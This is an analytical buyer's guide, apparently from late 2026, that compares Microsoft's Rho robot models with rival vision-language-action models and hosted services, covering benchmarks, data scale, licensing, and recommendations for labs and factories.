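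Even the narrower claim about Phi is doubtful. In December 2024, researchers from the University of Maryland and Microsoft, including Kolobov, published TraceVLA. One version of it was built on Phi-3-Vision, an earlier Phi model with about 4 billion parameters. Microsoft probably meant that Rho-alpha was the first Phi-based robot model it offered to other organisations, which may be true. The team had several years of experience with such models by the time Rho-alpha launched, which is more reassuring to a buyer than being first.

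### What Microsoft wants from robotics

In January, Microsoft said it was working on models and tools to let robot manufacturers, integrators and end users train, deploy and keep adapting their own cloud-hosted AI, using their own data. Customers would contribute their recordings and their knowledge of the job, while Microsoft would supply a starting model, the software and the computers. On its physical AI page, Microsoft Research explains that it involves others because "no single organization can cover all aspects of its development alone".

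The release of Rho fits this plan. In September, Microsoft Research argued for moving computation off the robot, and customers who accept that argument would have a reason to rent computers from Microsoft. But Rho users currently have to set up training and run the model without a hosted service like the one Physical Intelligence now offers.

Most of the partners named so far, such as Teradyne and the University of Washington, are technical. Nvidia supplies processors and simulation software that the Rho team relied on, but it is also a rival because it gives away GR00T, a model that does much the same job as Rho.

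The two roles are compatible because Nvidia can profit whichever model wins, as long as people train and run it on Nvidia hardware. It now offers nearly everything a robot developer needs. The Decoder's *Nvidia bets big on physical AI at GTC Taipei* lists, among other products, a reference humanoid for researchers, with a Unitree body, touch-sensitive five-fingered hands and an Nvidia computer. Nvidia and Microsoft also still cooperate elsewhere. On 1 December, the press release that promoted Nvidia's latest GR00T also announced an Nvidia framework for assessing the risks of AI models, to which Microsoft contributed.

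For a buyer, this means that choosing Rho over GR00T does not remove the dependence on Nvidia. It changes only who supplies the model.

### The alternatives in late 2026

**Physical Intelligence** offers an open model, π0.5, and sells access to its latest models through the Pi API, which it introduced in *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026). π0.5 is widely used but is no longer the company's best model. The newer π0.7 attracted attention for an experiment in which it folded clothes with two UR5e arms. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026) reports that the model had not trained on any folding demonstrations from these arms. It had learned folding on much smaller robots and had used the UR5e arms for other tasks.

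**Nvidia** announced GR00T 2 on 9 November. It is a world-action model, so it can also learn from videos of people, which contain no robot commands. Nvidia planned to release the weights and code in December, but had not named a licence when Maldonado (2026) published *Nvidia abre el software de GR00T 2 para robots en diciembre*.

**Google DeepMind** announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 a day later. Parada (2026) describes it in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* as the company's most capable VLA, with improvements in dexterity, reliability and safety. When version 2 came out in July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* that it could control a humanoid's entire body and let robots work as a team, but that its dexterity still lagged.

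**Ai2**, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, makes MolmoAct2. Its main attraction is that Ai2 has released training recordings as well as the model.

**Xiaomi** released Xiaomi-Robotics-1 in July with code and weights. It has one of the largest collections of recordings from hand-held grippers.

The robotics company RLWRLD developed RLDX-1 with the Korean university KAIST. The model is the most direct substitute for what Microsoft advertised in January, because it accepts touch and joint-torque readings as input and people can download it.

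**Figure**, an American manufacturer of humanoids, develops its Helix models for its own robots.

The table compares these models with Rho. The learning column covers learning from a robot's own attempts or from corrections. A dash marks a detail that a buyer should ask the developer about.

| Model | Size (parameters) | Main training data | Robots | Touch | Learning after deployment | Availability |
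|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rho | 5.2 billion | More than a dozen kinds of robot, then 260 to 300 hours from each target robot | Three two-armed robots | No | Corrections | Open weights |
| π0.5 | About 3.3 billion | Varied robots and web data | Many kinds of arm | No | Corrections, using FlowDAgger | Open weights |
| Latest π models | – | – | Two-armed robots, a wheel loader and others | – | Repeated finetuning on new data | Hosted service |
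| GR00T 2 | – | 403,000 hours of human video, 33,500 of grippers and robots | Several, including YAM arms | – | Reinforcement learning | Weights due in December |
| Gemini Robotics 2.5 | – | – | Version 2 controls whole humanoids | – | – | Proprietary |
| MolmoAct2 | – | Mixed robots, including 720 hours with two arms | One-armed and two-armed | – | – | Open weights and data |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | – | 100,000 hours of hand-held grippers, over 7,200 of robots | Xiaomi's home robots and others | – | – | Open weights |
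| RLDX-1 | Built on an 8-billion model | Public, in-house and generated data | Humanoids and a Franka arm | Yes | Optional reinforcement learning | Open weights |
| Helix | 7 billion plus 80 million (2025 version) | About 500 hours of teleoperation (2025 version) | Figure's humanoids | In the 2026 version | – | Proprietary |

Rho stands out for combining open weights, a version already trained on a buyer's type of robot, and a tested way of learning from corrections, though it is not the largest model or the one with the most data. The combination is valuable only if the buyer has one of the three robots or a very similar one.

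RLDX-1, built by Kim and colleagues, has a memory of past observations and a module for detecting motion. Rho lacks both and chooses its movements from the current pictures. On a humanoid called ALLEX, RLDX-1 succeeded in 91.7% of attempts at a task that required remembering which box held an object, while π0.5 and GR00T N1.6 both had success rates in the thirties. It picked moving objects off a conveyor belt in at least 87.5% of attempts, compared with no more than 29.2% for π0.5. These tests favour the features that the team had just added, but a buyer with a conveyor belt has good reason to want those features. The extra memory and senses did not make the model impractically slow, as the full version took 43.7 milliseconds per step on a powerful consumer graphics card after the team optimised the software.

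### More data or better adaptation

Rho's developers bet that a model can do well with a modest amount of data if it learns about the robot before it learns the task. Xiaomi and Nvidia have relied mainly on scale. At 2,000 working hours a year, one person would need 50 years to make Xiaomi's 100,000 hours of gripper recordings and about 200 years to make Nvidia's human video. The real recordings in Rho's three midtraining sets would take about five months, though its pretraining used more.

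The best argument for training larger models on more data comes from Xiaomi, which trained models of several sizes on different amounts of gripper data, gave them all the same later training on robots, and tested them in unfamiliar places with unfamiliar objects. Success rose steadily with both data and model size, with no sign of levelling off. More data also made new tasks easier to learn. With an average of less than 10 hours of demonstrations per task, Xiaomi's model succeeded 75% of the time on four complicated tasks, such as refilling a printer, while π0.5 succeeded 40% of the time.

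The individual scores are less consistent. Xiaomi's score for refilling the printer fell from 70% to 60% after its model trained on up to four times as many demonstrations. All the scores are multiples of ten, so there were probably only about ten attempts per task, and a change of one success isn't meaningful. At packing boxes, π0.5 scored 70% to Rho-alpha's 80% with the smaller set of demonstrations, and both scored 100% with the larger one. Heavy pretraining seems to matter less once a buyer has plenty of demonstrations, as the Rho team also found with midtraining.

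GR00T 2 makes an even stronger case for scale. 易 (2026), in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？*, an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that adding human video raised the model's average progress on 72 real-robot tasks from 50% to 70%. Nvidia also tested how quickly it could learn 50 tasks that the robot had never performed:

| Demonstrations per task | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40 |
| 1 | 71 |
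| 5 | 95 |

If this result holds for other people's tasks, it weakens the case for treating data and adaptation as alternatives, because enough data would itself make a model easy to adapt. Rho needed about 150 demonstrations, plus midtraining, to insert a plug 87% of the time.

Those figures are hard to compare directly. Five GR00T 2 demonstrations took less than three minutes in total, an average of under 36 seconds each. The tasks were new to the robot, but the training data may have included people or other robots performing similar ones. A high average can also hide a few tasks that the robot almost always fails, possibly including precise insertions.

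Nvidia's headline figure for untrained performance needs even more care. In *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), the company advertises that GR00T 2 completed 40 of the 50 tasks "at least once" without demonstrations, but the average success rate was only 40%. A robot that usually fails can still score well on this measure if it gets enough attempts. If it succeeded just 15% of the time at every task and had ten attempts at each, it would be expected to complete 80% of the tasks at least once.

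The strongest argument for Rho's approach is that a buyer can carry it out. A workshop can't record 100,000 hours of data, but it can record 150 demonstrations and then correct the robot 15 times where it still fails. Corrections also address problems specific to that workshop, such as a badly lit corner of the table, which even a very large general dataset may not cover. A buyer can also combine the approaches, since FlowDAgger works with π0.5 and Cosmos-Policy too.

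Microsoft's lead in learning from corrections is less secure than it looks. *Tencent and Qwen Trained Robot Policies Without Teleoperation*, by topicqueue, describes a closely related method, Flow Reversal Steering, from a group that includes Chelsea Finn and Sergey Levine, two of the founders of Physical Intelligence. The method takes a rough suggestion for a movement, runs it backwards through the model to find the matching noise, and moves to a nearby noise value that gives a better movement. Training the model on the results for less than a minute reportedly raised success rates by up to 95 percentage points. Physical Intelligence has not said whether it uses this method in its service, but its founders clearly know how to build something like Rho's latent policy.

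Current evidence suggests that scale is the more promising approach for companies building these models. Buyers, who don't have to choose an approach, should compare how much work each finished model needs before it can do their task.

### Open weights or a hosted service

With the Pi API, a customer uploads demonstrations, starts the finetuning on Physical Intelligence's computers and runs the resulting model over the internet. The customer needs no machine-learning engineers or expensive processors. One early user, Almond, makes a two-armed robot called Axol. After four days with the service, Almond had an Axol removing rough edges from spacers that go into other Axols. Another customer, Actor, uses a π model to drive an unoccupied wheel loader as part of a commercial job in Utah.

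The service also gives customers newer models than the company has released openly. That could be decisive, because Rho, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 and RLDX-1 are all claimed to have beaten π0.5, but nobody has published a comparison of Rho with Physical Intelligence's latest model.

The customer stories are selected, though, and Physical Intelligence presents them as videos without success rates. Like Microsoft's January videos, they show only that each robot did the job at least once. The company also acknowledges that some early users had trouble with their network connections.

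A hosted model also makes it harder to prove that a robot is safe and reliable. Physical Intelligence says it can rapidly update the models behind its API, but an acceptance test applies only to the version tested. A customer should therefore get a written promise that its finetuned model won't change without the customer's consent. The contract should also say who may train on the uploaded recordings, which may show a factory's products and methods.

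It also matters whether the supplier will last. Dina (2026), in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*, reported in late October that Physical Intelligence was seeking at least $1 billion at a valuation of about $20 billion. If it can raise that much, it is unlikely to close right away. But it has no revenue yet, so it doesn't know what customers will pay, and its prices and terms could change a great deal. A factory that relies on the API would have to replace its model if the service closed.

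Open weights avoid these problems. The buyer can keep a working version for as long as the hardware lasts, run it without an internet connection, and examine or modify it. Other people can improve it too. Multiverse Computing shrank π0.5 by 60%, and according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI*, the smaller models run on a cheap onboard computer whose 8 GB of memory was too little for the original. One of them scored 30.8% on the MolmoSpaces benchmark, against 20.5% for the original. Shrinking a model doesn't normally improve it, so additional training probably explains the higher score. Customers of a hosted service have to wait for the supplier to make such improvements.

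Anyone planning to build on an "open" robot model needs to check what has been released and on what terms. In June, topicqueue compared two Chinese releases announced at about the same time. Tencent had published its robot model's weights and training code under Apache 2.0, a licence that allows commercial use. Alibaba's Qwen team had announced a suite of robot models, but companies could get the weights only through a pilot programme.

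A company without engineers to fine-tune an open model would probably make faster progress with the Pi API, as long as its robot can tolerate a lost connection.

### A general model or one tied to a robot

Physical Intelligence, Nvidia and Google want one model to work on many kinds of robot, partly because of data. If a skill learned on one robot carries over to another, each new recording is useful for other robots too, and a buyer can replace its arms without starting again. The π0.7 folding experiment supports this, and so does an experiment with GR00T 2. YAM arms reportedly assembled a toy truck in 60% of attempts after the model had trained on demonstrations of that task recorded only with hand-held grippers. In another test, a robot lined a laboratory funnel with filter paper and wetted it in 65% of attempts, having learned the task only from people doing it.

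Those results are remarkable for robots with no demonstrations of their own, but a robot that fails four times in ten is not ready for a production line. GR00T 2 also still needs some general recordings from the new robot to learn how its body moves, a need that Rho's midtraining also meets.

A company that makes both the robot and the model can design them together. It can put cameras and touch sensors where they will help the model, record every demonstration with the hands the robot will use, and test each update on identical machines. The buyer also has a single supplier to call when something breaks. Figure does this with its humanoids. Genesis AI designed Eno, a robot on a mobile base, alongside its own GENE model, but gave no technical specifications or training details when it unveiled Eno in June.

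The drawback of an integrated robot is that the customer depends on its manufacturer. If the robot proves too slow or too expensive, the customer may lose the trained skills along with the hardware. An integrated robot makes most sense for a buyer who wants a complete machine for a job the manufacturer has already demonstrated, with success rates from a site like the buyer's.

Rho and RLDX-1 fall between these extremes, since each has a general model and versions for particular robots. This is a sensible compromise while general models have to be adapted to each new robot body. If results like those of GR00T 2 prove reliable, the case for robot-specific versions will weaken, because five demonstrations might be enough to teach a model both a new robot and a task.

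### Large general models as robot controllers

The bigger threat to models like Rho may come from AI not designed for robots. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 74.8% on RoboLab-120, a benchmark for robot control. Anthropic reported that its Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on the two-armed tasks of RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark. Xiaomi's specialised model led the RoboDojo table in July with an average success rate of 13.93%, and the runner-up had 8.80%. The two sets of RoboDojo tasks may not match exactly, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

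At the conference where Nvidia introduced GR00T 2, Jim Fan, the company's head of robotics research, joked that winter was coming for people in his field. If a general model can control a robot, there may be less reason to build a specialized model.

Speed is the main obstacle. GPT-6 Astra took 18.56 seconds for each inference in that test. A fast version of GR00T 2 predicts its movements in about 0.124 seconds, which is about 150 times faster. The Rho team's plug test allowed 30 seconds per attempt, so GPT-6 Astra would have time for one decision and about 11 seconds of movement. If the prongs then caught on the rim, the attempt would end before the model could respond. A simulator can pause while a model computes, so a high simulated score does not show that the model could control a real arm in time.

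But a general model can also control a robot indirectly, by writing a program that moves the arm or by choosing a series of simpler skills for a VLA to carry out. Nvidia's GR00T 2 supports the second arrangement with an interface that lets AI agents run skills in sequence and recover from errors. With a reasoning model planning and checking the work, GR00T 2 tried to assemble three kinds of toy 100 times each, and succeeded 97 or 98 times with each kind. Google sells a separate model for this role. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes it as able to interpret video, operate software tools and coordinate several robots.

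The toy result doesn't show how much the planner contributed, because GR00T 2 might have done well alone. Hi-VLA, a DeepMind study, made a more useful comparison on a real two-armed robot. According to topicqueue's summary, a carefully designed division between planner and controller did better than both a single VLA and "naive" divisions. Connecting a capable planner to Rho therefore won't necessarily produce a better robot.

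For toolbox packing, a careful design could use a planner that looks at the table and tells Rho to lift the tray, place it in the box, close the lid and fasten the latch, checking the result after each step. At 18.56 seconds per check, four checks would take 74 seconds, more than the 60 seconds the Rho team allowed for the whole task. The planner would have to be faster, or check one step while the arms worked on the next. It would also need to phrase its commands like those in Rho's demonstrations, because nobody has tested how well Rho follows commands worded differently.

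Even when a task is broken into stages, a model may be unable to join them. ATOM-Bench, a test with real robots, found that models that had mastered individual skills still failed when they had to combine them in unfamiliar ways. One likely reason is that each skill leaves the arms and objects in positions from which the next skill has never started. In the toolbox example, Rho might have learned to close the lid only from a gripper position a few centimetres away from where it released the tray. A planner can detect that failure but can't supply the movement Rho hasn't learned.

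General models can also help to train small ones. In an Nvidia project called ENPIRE, coding agents ran the whole process of improving a robot, including resetting the scene, starting the trials, reading research papers and rewriting the training code. They reportedly reached about 99% success on four tasks involving contact. Using eight robots instead of one cut the training time for a pushing task from five hours to two. Nvidia had released no code when topicqueue covered the project in June, and the results came from a single setup. If other teams can reproduce them, a workshop might one day have an agent do the finetuning that currently needs a specialist.

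Small models are unlikely to be replaced soon, but general models are taking over the work of understanding unusual requests and planning long tasks. A small model still has the advantage in movements that need a response several times a second, in places without a reliable connection, and wherever running a large model all day would cost too much. Rho is well suited to that narrower job. Bagaria and colleagues have proposed pairing it with a model such as GPT-6 Astra, and testing the pair would now be more informative than another comparison with π0.5.

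This could change quickly. GPT-6 Astra would match the response time of the fast version of GR00T 2 if its own halved about seven times. A buyer should therefore avoid a long contract for any one controller and keep its own demonstrations, which it can use to train or test later controllers.

### A research lab

A university lab with a pair of YAM or Franka arms should probably start with the matching version of Rho, because the lab can study every stage from finetuning to corrections. It should keep π0.5 as a second model, because many teams use π0.5 for comparison.

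MolmoAct2 is a better choice for research on training data, since Rho's own robot recordings are mostly private. For a lab that studies touch, a better choice is RLDX-1 or FTP-1, the touch model by Yuan and colleagues, whose weights, code and data are all public. GR00T 2 will be worth considering once its weights are out, especially for a lab that wants to learn from human video.

### A factory with UR arms

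A factory that wants its two UR5e arms to pack small tools should first check whether it can keep the parts in fixed positions, before considering any AI model. If it can, a conventional program will be faster and more reliable.

If the positions have to vary, Rho-UR-AI-Trainer is the obvious model to try first, because it was trained on hundreds of hours of similar work with the same arms. The factory can run it on its own premises and keep one approved version in use. But Rho packed the toolbox completely in fewer than half of its attempts, so the factory should expect to add demonstrations and corrections and keep a person nearby.

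The Pi API is the natural competitor because of π0.7's results with UR5e arms. The factory could record one set of demonstrations, finetune both models on it, and compare them in the same trials. It should choose the hosted model only if it is clearly better and the supplier accepts conditions on updates and data. GR00T 2 may become a third candidate. Docca reports that Siemens is evaluating it for industrial uses and that Foxconn is applying it to server manufacturing, which suggests serious interest but doesn't establish that it works well enough for either company.

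Rho-alpha is worth applying for if the job involves contact that is out of sight, such as pushing in connectors behind a panel. The factory should ask Microsoft for the model's success rates with and without touch sensing before assigning any engineers to it.

### A firm with an unusual robot

A firm whose robot has suction cups, many-fingered hands or a driving base gains little from Rho's three special versions. It could finetune Rho-base but would probably need many more recordings than the owner of a supported robot.

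For a firm with no machine-learning team, the Pi API looks like the best place to start. Its users already include the operator of a wheel loader, a machine very different from a tabletop arm. The firm should begin with one simple task and a small set of demonstrations, and agree in advance on the success rate that would justify continuing.

A firm with its own engineers could wait for GR00T 2 and test whether the model's skills transfer to the new body. For a humanoid, RLDX-1 is available now and has been tested on two such robots, while Gemini Robotics may suit a firm that needs whole-body control. If only the gripper is unusual, replacing it with an ordinary one may be the cheapest solution.
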